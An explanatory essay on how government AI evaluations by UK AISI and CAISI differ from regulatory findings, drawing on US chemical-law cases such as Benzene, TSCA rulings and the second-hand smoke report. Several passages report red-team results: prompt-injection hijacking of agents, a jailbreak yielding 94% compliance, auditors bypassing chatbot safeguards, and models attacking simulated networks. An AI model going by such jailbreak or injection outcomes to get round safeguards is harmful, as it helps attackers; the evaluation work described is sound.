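# Separating scientific assessments of AI risk from regulatory findings of fact

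## What separates a risk assessment from a regulatory finding?

A scientific assessment officially evaluates the evidence about a risk but does not itself impose or permit any legal measure. A regulatory finding is a formal conclusion of fact by an authority with the legal power to make it. A health institute that reviews whether a solvent causes cancer has made an assessment. If an environment agency then concludes, under a statute, that the solvent is dangerous enough to restrict, it has made a finding, even if it adopted the institute's review almost word for word.

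The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence because governments run frontier AI evaluations, which are structured tests of the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs them in Britain, and a centre in the Commerce Department (CAISI) runs them in the United States. Most such bodies say that they are not regulators and that their results are not verdicts. Whether that position is sensible depends on what a finding can do that an assessment cannot. American chemical regulation is a useful comparison because agencies, companies and courts have fought over that question there for about fifty years.

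### Why regulators need a predicate

A legal predicate is a fact that a law requires someone to establish before an authority may use a power or before a duty applies. For a speeding fine, the predicate is that the car exceeded the limit. Legislatures give agencies large powers and use predicates to set conditions on those powers that a court can check.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a leading account of this distinction in a 1980 case known as Benzene. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. It reasoned that because benzene causes cancer and nobody had proved a safe level, it should assume some risk at any level and set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the change would require about $266 million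 in capital spending and reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

The evidence about exposure at 10 ppm was thin. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers declined to treat this as proof, because the three had probably handled other carcinogens and there were no known leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that estimate and offered no figure of its own.

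The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority read the statute as requiring OSHA to find first that the workplace posed a "significant risk", which it had never done. The fifth thought Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its lawmaking power. The four reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Without a threshold, OSHA could have imposed enormous costs over any of thousands of suspected carcinogens, based on testimony that it posed some risk, however small. Three of the four also suggested how much risk is enough. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

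The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, states its predicate in its text. Under section 6, in the U.S. Code, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has both the power and the duty to restrict a chemical once it determines that the chemical "presents an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". EPA may not consider costs when it makes this determination, but may consider them when it chooses among restrictions. For example, EPA (2025) determined that 1,3-butadiene, a chemical used to make rubber and plastics, presents an unreasonable risk, driven by what workers inhale, and the EPA announcement tied the finding to 11 industrial settings.

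How much evidence a regulator needs depends on how the legislature worded the condition for acting. The federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites covers substances that "may present substantial danger". In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that a scientifically supported possibility of serious harm meets that standard, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The same laboratory data could therefore be enough under that law but fall well short under one that requires a finding that a substance "presents an unreasonable risk".

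In September 2026, however, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride and the determination they rested on. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* quotes the judges as writing that unreasonable risk "is not a factual finding but a prudential baseline set by the statute". National Law Review's *The East Fork Decision* likewise describes the term as a legal conclusion that does not simply follow from EPA's risk numbers. The ruling binds only courts in that circuit, but the point seems right more generally. An agency that makes a finding of this kind both estimates a risk and decides whether that much risk is too much. A scientific assessor can make the estimate, but its expertise does not settle how much risk is too much.

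### Hazard, risk, and what the finding is about

A hazard is a capacity to cause harm. Risk also depends on exposure, which includes who encounters the hazard, how often, at what dose and with what protection. EPA considers both hazard and exposure when it evaluates a chemical. In Benzene, nobody seriously disputed the hazard, but OSHA lacked a finding about the risk at 10 ppm.

AI tests mostly measure something closer to hazard than to risk. A model that can break into a simulated company network has a dangerous ability, but the risk depends on who can access the model, whether its safeguards hold, how well real networks are defended, and whether attackers already have other tools that work as well.

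A finding must also be about something specific. OSHA's limit covered benzene across whole industries, except petrol stations, and accused no particular company. A conclusion about one named product directly affects its maker. The U.S. Code, for instance, requires a manufacturer, distributor or retailer of a consumer product to tell the regulator immediately if it obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that the product creates an "unreasonable risk of serious injury or death". That wording does not limit the information to the firm's own research, so an outsider's test report could conceivably trigger the duty. A survey of what current AI models can do is about a class of products, whereas an evaluation of a particular model, before or after release, is about one company's product, and that company has good reason to care what the evaluator calls its conclusion.

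A regulatory finding can fail if the agency evaluates the wrong unit. The Fifth Circuit held that EPA had no authority to judge methylene chloride "as a whole" and had to evaluate each use of it. An AI regulator would face a similar question about whether to evaluate each version of a model separately, or the same model separately with and without its safeguards.

### Four routes to legal force

Suppose a government institute tests an AI model and reports that "the model completed the simulated attack in 8 of 10 runs". That sentence doesn't change anyone's legal position when the institute publishes it, but it could later do so in four ways.

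**A law names it as a trigger.** Imagine a statute under which any model that completes a listed simulated attack in more than half of its runs needs a licence. Eight of ten is more than half, so the model needs one. This is an automatic trigger: the conclusion has consequences with no further decision by anyone. The doubts drop out as well. Nobody has to ask whether the simulation resembles a real network, or whether ten runs are enough. (A model that succeeds exactly half the time in the long run would still score 8 or better in about 5% of ten-run tests, by luck.)

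TSCA contains something close to this. EPA had scored chemicals for how long they persist in the environment and how far they build up in living things, as part of a plan for deciding what to assess. In 2016 Congress ordered the agency to write rules for toxic chemicals with high enough scores, without requiring a new risk evaluation. EPA kept some judgement, since it still had to conclude that people or the environment were likely to be exposed. One of the chemicals was the flame retardant decaBDE, and the Ninth Circuit (2026) sent EPA's rule back for leaving out several sources of exposure. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the court held that under this part of the Act EPA could not use low exposure to justify leaving a source unregulated. Scores made to set priorities for assessment thus ended up limiting EPA's discretion over what to regulate.

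A regulator makes an assessment its own finding through an adoption step, which is a separate, reasoned decision. The best-known American example is EPA's 2009 endangerment finding on greenhouse gases, which drew heavily on other bodies' scientific reviews. For the invented AI test, a regulator with power over models that pose a "significant risk" would have to justify inferring a significant risk in the world from eight successes in a simulation. It would need evidence on access, safeguards and defences that the test never collected.

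In the benzene case, the regulator skipped this work. OSHA had a research arm, NIOSH, with no power to set limits. In 1974 NIOSH saw no reason to lower the limit, because all the known leukaemia cases involved very high exposures. Two years later it called the causal link "conclusive" and recommended 1 ppm, while acknowledging that it still lacked data relating dose to disease. OSHA adopted that limit without making the finding needed to support it. The four justices insisted that a standard must rest on findings the agency actually made, and that a court will not supply ones it might have made.

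**A court reviews it as agency action.** The model's developer might sue the institute to have the report set aside. US courts generally review only final agency action, which is a completed agency decision with legal consequences. A statement that the model fails a federal standard, and that agencies must therefore stop buying it, would probably qualify, but a bare "8 of 10" probably would not. A court that agrees to hear the case has accepted that the report has legal consequences, and it can uphold the report or strike it down.

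Under TSCA, EPA's determination that a chemical does not present an unreasonable risk is final agency action on the day EPA issues the order. A determination that the chemical does present such a risk becomes final only with the rule that follows, perhaps years later. This difference makes sense because the favourable determination closes the federal question, whereas the adverse one only begins a rulemaking. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* points out that the favourable determination also overrides state restrictions on the same use.

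A litigant may offer a risk assessment as evidence. For example, a hospital that loses its records to an attack might sue the AI developer and use the assessment to argue that the developer should have known of the danger. The institute that wrote the assessment is not a party to the case and may not want to be involved. The judge decides whether to admit the assessment, and the judge or jury decides what it proves, so any finding is the court's.

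The closest chemical example is fluoride. Private groups used a TSCA provision for citizen petitions to take EPA to trial, and in 2024 a federal judge concluded that fluoride at levels typical of US drinking water poses an unreasonable risk and ordered EPA to regulate it. The standard of proof was the ordinary civil one, a "preponderance of the evidence" (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*). In May 2026 an appeals court threw out the order, faulting the judge for "commandeering the case" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *EPA Order to Regulate Fluoride in Water Overturned on Appeal*), but did not decide whether fluoride is dangerous (Beveridge & Diamond, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*). For a year and a half, a court's finding of unreasonable risk stood even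 though EPA had never made that finding and was contesting it.

The institute controls very little of this. It chooses its words and its tests. Legislators, regulators and litigants choose what to do with them.

### Should an assessor make findings at all?

One reason for an evaluator to decline to make regulatory findings is to protect its access to AI companies' systems. Where testing is voluntary, evaluators depend on companies to hand over unreleased models, versions without safeguards and internal documents. A company will presumably be less forthcoming if the result could keep its product off the market. This argument is weaker for an evaluator that can legally compel access.

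Speed is a better argument for separating risk assessments from regulatory findings. TSCA allows three years for a risk evaluation and two more for a final rule, plus extensions, and EPA misses even those deadlines. It finished evaluating the flame retardant HBCD in September 2020 and owed a proposed rule within a year. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the government expected in its 2026 agenda to propose one in September 2026. Developers replace AI models within months, so a finding on that schedule would describe a system that hardly anyone still used.

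By mid-2026 litigants had challenged EPA's rules on methylene chloride, chrysotile asbestos, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. The litigation also extends to the science behind the rules. Mondaq reports that the judges in the methylene chloride case criticised EPA for basing one exposure limit on a single study of twelve people, and another on a rat study rather than three human studies. Assessors who expect that treatment may start writing to satisfy judges. Independence also suffers if a number determines whether a product stays on sale, because everyone with a stake in the product then has a reason to pressure whoever produces the number.

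The obvious objection to an assessment is that nobody has to act on it. An unreasonable-risk determination sets a deadline for EPA to propose a rule, and outsiders can sue to enforce it. In April 2026 a campaign group sued EPA for missing its deadline to propose a rule on older uses of asbestos, and a consent decree obliged the agency to complete ten more risk evaluations by the end of the year. A result such as "8 of 10 runs" could not lead to a comparable suit. The product can stay on sale after the report is published, and its maker can truthfully say that no authority has found it unsafe. Makers of safe products also lose an official clearance that would carry weight elsewhere.

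The history of chemical regulation does not show that formal findings reliably protect people. EPA issued a rule in 1989 to phase out most uses of asbestos. A court largely struck it down in 1991 because the agency had not shown that it chose the least burdensome approach, and many uses stayed legal for decades, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) recounts. The methylene chloride rule banned 40 uses and fell after a ten-year process. But these were failures of particular statutes and justifications, and they give no reason to think that an assessment alone would have taken either substance off the market.

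How much is lost by declining to make a finding therefore depends on who else can make it. NIOSH could leave the finding to OSHA, which had a statute, a predicate and the power to act, even though it used them badly. Where there is no such regulator, an evaluator that declines leaves the question to companies, customers and, after someone is harmed, the courts.

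## What do government AI evaluators say their results mean?

Britain and the United States run the two best-known government bodies that test frontier AI, and neither claims to decide whether a model is acceptable. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was launched at a summit in November 2023. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, explained how others should read its results. It said that its tests were not comprehensive, that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to companies. It described itself as "not a regulator" but "a secondary check", and companies remained responsible for what they released.

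Government evaluators decline to call a model safe largely because of how testing works. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped too early. Tests can therefore show much more firmly that a dangerous ability exists than that it doesn't. A regulator may have to decide despite this uncertainty, as EPA does when it determines that a chemical presents no unreasonable risk. Evaluators have a different reason for not calling a model too dangerous to release, because that judgement, like whether a risk is unreasonable, goes beyond anything a test can measure.

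In November 2024, on its first anniversary, the AI Safety Institute repeated that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and wrote that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. It had evaluated 16 models by then but could not publish everything, since results often contained sensitive material. But it wrote that the tests gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", so it expected others to act on them. In the same statement, the institute reported a government plan to put it on a statutory footing and called this a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. This suggests that it thought it had too little of both.

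Two years later the AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the same department, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before release and says that collaborating closely with AI companies gives it a privileged view of how they work. Its description of itself mentions no statute or powers. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also notes that the institute lacks direct regulatory powers.

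UK AISI still has influence. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT 5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. A company that learns of a flaw before release can fix it without any authority having made a finding, but this depends on the company wanting to fix it.

### An assessment with no verdict

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* describes a mission that includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten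 national security, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre therefore evaluates AI models while also representing the interests of the country that makes most of the leading ones.

CAISI's measurements can still be careful. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates the capabilities, security and safeguards of a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and compares it with earlier American and Chinese models. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI judged that it was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Overall, it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and in hacking ability it roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

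For each topic, CAISI puts its overall judgement, its own test results and the developer's claims in separate boxes, so a reader can reject the judgement and still use the test results. On coding, Z.ai had placed its model, GLM-5.2, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on its own private software test.

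The "probably" also makes sense given the scores, because chance could account for the gaps between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a rival Chinese open-weight model. On the private software test, which asks a model to rewrite tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, plus or minus 4.5 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%, plus or minus 5.4. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 led by 91.4% to 90.4%, each plus or minus about two points.

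To rank models overall, CAISI combines many tests using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), then rescaled the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI chose the formula because it is simple and predicts well. But it uses a single number for a model's ability, and GLM-5.2's ability varies by subject. GLM-5.2 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test (98.6% against 100%) but scored about half as much on ExploitBench (21.4% against 40.7%), where models try to turn known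 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking, which partly addresses this problem.

An error bar calculated within one test setup can't include the effect of changing the setup. CAISI gave the ExploitBench score a margin of 0.9 points. About two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. The difference is well over twice the margin. The joint document doesn't explain it, but a change in the test setup seems the most likely cause. NIST has itself warned that common ways of reporting benchmarks can misstate uncertainty so badly that nobody can sensibly base a decision on the results.

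CAISI states its test conditions. It tested the American models' hacking ability with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, to find the most they could do, and tested safeguards on the versions the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who had downloaded the model would. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. CAISI adds that people who run their own copy can remove the refusals, so its results understate how easily they could misuse the model.

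CAISI doesn't conclude that GLM-5.2 is acceptable or unacceptable. It calls the results on safeguards and security "mixed". It doesn't advise businesses to avoid the model or the government to restrict it, and it doesn't say what level of hacking ability would be too high. CAISI compares GLM-5.2 with other models, whereas a regulatory finding would compare it with a threshold. For instance, GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but that doesn't show whether the American models block enough. A regulator that wanted to rely on the assessment would have to supply the missing standard, much as OSHA needed its own finding of significant risk before it could rely on NIOSH's advice about benzene.

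UK AISI and CAISI came closer to a claim about the real world in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators inferred that it can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. They listed what the simulation lacked, including active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. They labelled the assessment preliminary, partly because the overall hacking score was based only on ExploitBench.

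The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the model matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. That put it four to seven months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. The institute treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and it ruled out drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. Unlike CAISI, it also offered advice, writing that defenders have a short window to prepare before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

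The number of months a model is behind the frontier is hard to use in a law, because evaluators can reach different figures for the same model. UK AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with a model released five months earlier on its short hacking tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Both can be right, since one figure concerns hacking and the other a broad mix of abilities. A rule for models "within six months of the frontier" would cover DeepSeek V4 Pro by UK AISI's figure but not by CAISI's.

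### When politicians supply the conclusion

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Testers tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents built on the leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI concluded that these weaknesses "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

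In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further, declaring that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, so its results don't cover French or Canadian models. A weakness to hijacking also matters far more for an agent with access to a firm's email than for a chatbot that suggests recipes. Ministers are entitled to draw policy conclusions, and Lutnick may have had other grounds for his, but an adoption step would have required him to give them. His statement also appeared above CAISI's key findings, so readers saw the policy before the evidence. When CAISI (2026) announced the GLM-5.2 results the following July, it quoted no minister.

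Members of Congress do the same with results from their own auditors. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators got past the safeguards on all four in under 12 hours and obtained information that could be used in an attack. The auditors accepted Anthropic's point that they had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons between products. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, concluded from it that Congress "must quickly take up and pass legislation". Her conclusion requires less evidence than Lutnick's did, because one failure on each product is enough to show that safeguards can fail.

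Politics can also affect an assessment earlier, through the choice of what to test. The administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, and the DeepSeek evaluation did so. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, went along with about 26% of such talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains no such test. Readers would therefore get a different picture of Chinese AI from each document, even if every number were accurate.

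### International syntheses

Two international bodies review published research instead of testing models. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The British government launched the project after the 2023 summit. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it provided the secretariat, while 30 countries, the UN and the EU contributed expertise. The 2026 edition, published in February, carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. Expert advisers nominated by governments could comment on drafts, but the independent writers, led by Bengio, had the final say over the content, and they recommend no particular policies.

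Governments are more closely involved in the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with the first due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

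Both bodies mostly describe what AI systems in general can do and how strong the evidence is. This leaves any one company with less to dispute, but a regulator would find it hard to act against a particular model based on a general review.

### CAISI's independence in 2026

CAISI has no rule like the one that gives Bengio's writers the final say, and in 2026 officials outside the centre intervened in its leadership and its publications. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, but he was gone within days. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In the department's milder account, reported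 by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead.

In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. Within days, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order, the Journal reported. CAISI continued testing models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for model evaluation to give more weight to security. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

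There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of which model can break into which systems would help attackers. UK AISI withholds results too. But the June instruction covered model assessments in general, and it came from outside the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June. He supported a larger role for the National Security Agency but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and businesses used its findings (Budd, 2026).

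The halt was partial. CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. Both assessments cover Chinese models, which CAISI had to evaluate under the AI Action Plan, and neither could embarrass an American developer. Between the two releases, Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

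In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify these actions, citing reports that the White House had ousted both directors and blocked assessments (Khanna, 2026). He also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, since its latest evaluations no longer included those results. He asked for answers by 1 September.

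The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on 12 October. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some of the centre's work with outsiders was still made public. Later in October the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the centre, meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

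AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* quotes critics who fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objected that officials were treating model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret. He said decisions this consequential need public explanation.

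The argument for the move is that White House decision-makers need to hear from CAISI. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should sit closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Others told AP that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its regular budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's account of the summer gives some support to the case for closer ties. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the government imposed export controls on them, yet its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. UK AISI also has close links to government. Its director and vice-chair have both served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer counts such links among that institute's strengths.

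Officials restricted what CAISI published and changed who ran it, but none of these accounts identifies an altered test result, which is what critics fear most. Outsiders would struggle to tell if a result had been altered. UK AISI and CAISI have both published on GLM-5.2, so readers can compare their findings, which broadly agree on hacking. Nobody outside can check an assessment that way if it stays inside the White House. Closer ties would be easier to defend if CAISI could still publish its methods and results without permission from the officials it advises.

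No law gives CAISI that right. Congress has not written its duties into statute, though a pending bill would. The Hindustan Times article *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that the administration replaced Cairncross in November. His successor could drop the restriction on publishing as informally as Cairncross imposed it.

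## How much does a disclaimer protect a report in court?

An American judge does not have to accept an agency's description of its own report, including government evaluators' statements that their results are not verdicts. A disclaimer offers some protection when a company sues to have the report set aside, though judges give more weight to what Congress wrote and how other regulators have used the report. It offers very little when someone submits the report as evidence in a lawsuit against a third party.

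### The test for suing over a report

The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how US agencies make decisions, lets people challenge final agency action in court. Judges use a two-part test from the Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) to decide whether an action is final. The action must mark the "consummation" of the agency's decision-making, so a draft or a tentative view doesn't count. It must also settle someone's "rights or obligations" or have "legal consequences".

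The document in that case looked like advice. It was the Fish and Wildlife Service's opinion on how the use of reservoir water would affect endangered fish, written for the Bureau of Reclamation, which manages federal dams. The Bureau still decided how to use the water, but the opinion allowed it to harm the fish if it met certain conditions, and ignoring the opinion could bring heavy fines or prison. The Court held that the opinion changed the Bureau's legal position, so people who wanted the water could challenge the opinion.

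In 1992 and 1994 the Court had rejected similar challenges to a census report and to a list of military bases to close. Both documents went to the president, who made the final decision. He had to accept or reject the list of bases as a whole, which gave the people who wrote it great influence, but the Court did not think that influence alone made the list reviewable.

### Second-hand smoke

In January 1993 EPA published a report concluding that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers and kills about 3,000 of them a year in the United States. The agency classified the smoke in Group A, its category for known human carcinogens. EPA wrote the report under a 1986 law on radon and indoor air. In section 404 of that law, Congress limited the agency to research and related work and denied it authority for "any regulatory program". Nobody could enforce the report against a cigarette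 maker, but Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and other tobacco interests sued over it within six months.

A federal district judge in North Carolina accepted that the report imposed no legal duties, but he agreed to hear the case because of the report's practical effects. The General Services Administration, which runs the government's vehicle fleet, had relied partly on the report when it banned smoking in its vehicles. The judge also expected the public to panic at any link between a product and cancer.

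In 1998 the judge struck down the report's first six chapters and its appendices. Congress had required EPA to consult an advisory group that included industry, and he found that EPA had left out the tobacco companies. He wrote that EPA would "very possibly" have reached different conclusions if it had dealt with their objections. He also found that EPA had "cherry picked" its data. Raul and Zampa (2002), in *Deeper Judicial Scrutiny Needed for Agencies' Use of Science*, praised the ruling as carefully reasoned and wanted other courts to follow it. Their publisher, the Washington Legal Foundation, had filed a brief in the appeal.

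In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the Fourth Circuit threw out the lower court's ruling. Both sides agreed that the report was EPA's final position, so it passed the first part of the Bennett test. It failed the second because Congress had denied the report any regulatory effect, and the judges did not think they could give it one. GSA and everyone else remained "free to embrace or disregard" the report, so whoever imposed a smoking ban was responsible for it. The judges also worried that if pressure on third parties were enough to make a report reviewable, companies could sue over almost anything the government published.

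This reasoning protects a badly made report as well as a good one. The Fourth Circuit called EPA's exclusion of the tobacco industry "unexplained" and the legal questions "substantial", yet held that it had no power to decide them. The companies could have challenged GSA's smoking ban instead, and the government suggested that it might not have objected. But when a restaurant owner reads the report and bans smoking, there is no government action to challenge, so the companies have nobody to sue.

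The protection also came late. EPA spent more than nine years defending the report, and a court order voided most of it for over four of those years. The report's main conclusion has held up well, and the US Surgeon General reached the same conclusion in 2006 from a larger body of research.

EPA won mainly because of section 404. An agency that only prints "this is not a regulation" on a report's cover has a weaker defence, as the health department had already found.

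### The federal carcinogen list

Since 1978, Congress has required the health secretary to publish a list of substances "known" or "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans. The National Toxicology Program, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, prepares the list. The secretary moved dioxin from "reasonably anticipated" to "known." Dioxin forms when paper mills bleach pulp and when hospitals burn PVC plastic. Brevet Industries, which made plastic connectors for heart surgery, sued. It argued that a "known" carcinogen needed sufficient evidence from studies of disease in people, whereas the department had also relied on evidence of how dioxin acts on human and animal tissue.

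In *Tozzi v. U.S. Department of Health & Human Services* (D.C. Circuit, 2001), HHS argued that its list of carcinogens was "for informational purposes only" and that it didn't regulate anything based on a listing. The court said that this description, taken alone, "might well" have made the listing unreviewable, but held that it could review the listing because it created duties under other agencies' rules. OSHA required manufacturers to label every listed substance as a carcinogen, and some mining and state rules also relied on the list. The court also gave some weight to the fact that HHS had announced the change in the Federal Register and had to follow the same elaborate process to remove a substance as to add one.

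The judges also wrote that when the government attaches a word like "carcinogen" to a product, the probability of economic harm "increases exponentially". They were discussing standing, which is whether a plaintiff has suffered the kind of injury that lets it sue. Brevet had good evidence of such an injury. More than 95% of its sales depended on hospitals continuing to use PVC, and a hospital company that bought over $3 billion of medical supplies a year had announced that it would look for alternatives. That injury gave Brevet standing, but a damaging label alone does not make a report reviewable. The court could review this one because of the duties tied to the list.

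HHS still won. The deciding question was whether a paragraph allowing other kinds of evidence applied to both categories or only to the lower one. The judges deferred to the department's reading, partly because the published version did not indent the paragraph. Since 2019 the Supreme Court has made such deference harder to get, so an agency can no longer count on winning so easily.

OSHA's labelling duty ran from 1985 to 2012, according to ISHN's *Explaining the inexplicable*, so the main federal rule behind the decision has since changed. OSHA still requires safety data sheets to mention whether a chemical is on HHS's list, but a court might find that a weaker basis for review. OSHA's rule exposed the list to lawsuits and its revision may have reduced that exposure, but HHS had little say in either.

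### Ranking products without regulating them

The D.C. Circuit distinguished the list of carcinogens from a guide to respirators that it had refused to review in 1988. The guide ranked respirators by how well they protect workers, so it was much closer to an AI evaluation than the list is. A manufacturer ranked near the bottom could lose sales. But no statute had ordered the ranking, no other rule depended on it, and EPA had repeatedly told readers that the guide did not describe legal requirements.

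A newer case makes it harder to tell when a non-binding report has legal consequences. In 2022 EPA advised that people could drink water containing up to 10 nanograms per litre of HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical, over a lifetime without harm. Congress had written that such health advisories "are not regulations", and EPA described this one as non-enforceable. The Chemours Company, which uses the chemical, pointed out that Utah had used EPA's advisory levels in its permits for injecting waste underground. In *The Chemours Company FC, LLC v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Third Circuit answered that Utah had done this independently, so any legal consequences came from Utah's rules.

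This is hard to reconcile with Tozzi, where OSHA had also decided independently to attach a duty to another agency's list. The cases differ in that Congress had expressly said that water advisories were not regulations but had set no such limit on the carcinogen list. Still, the two courts seem to disagree about whether an agency must defend its report in court because another regulator has based a rule on it.

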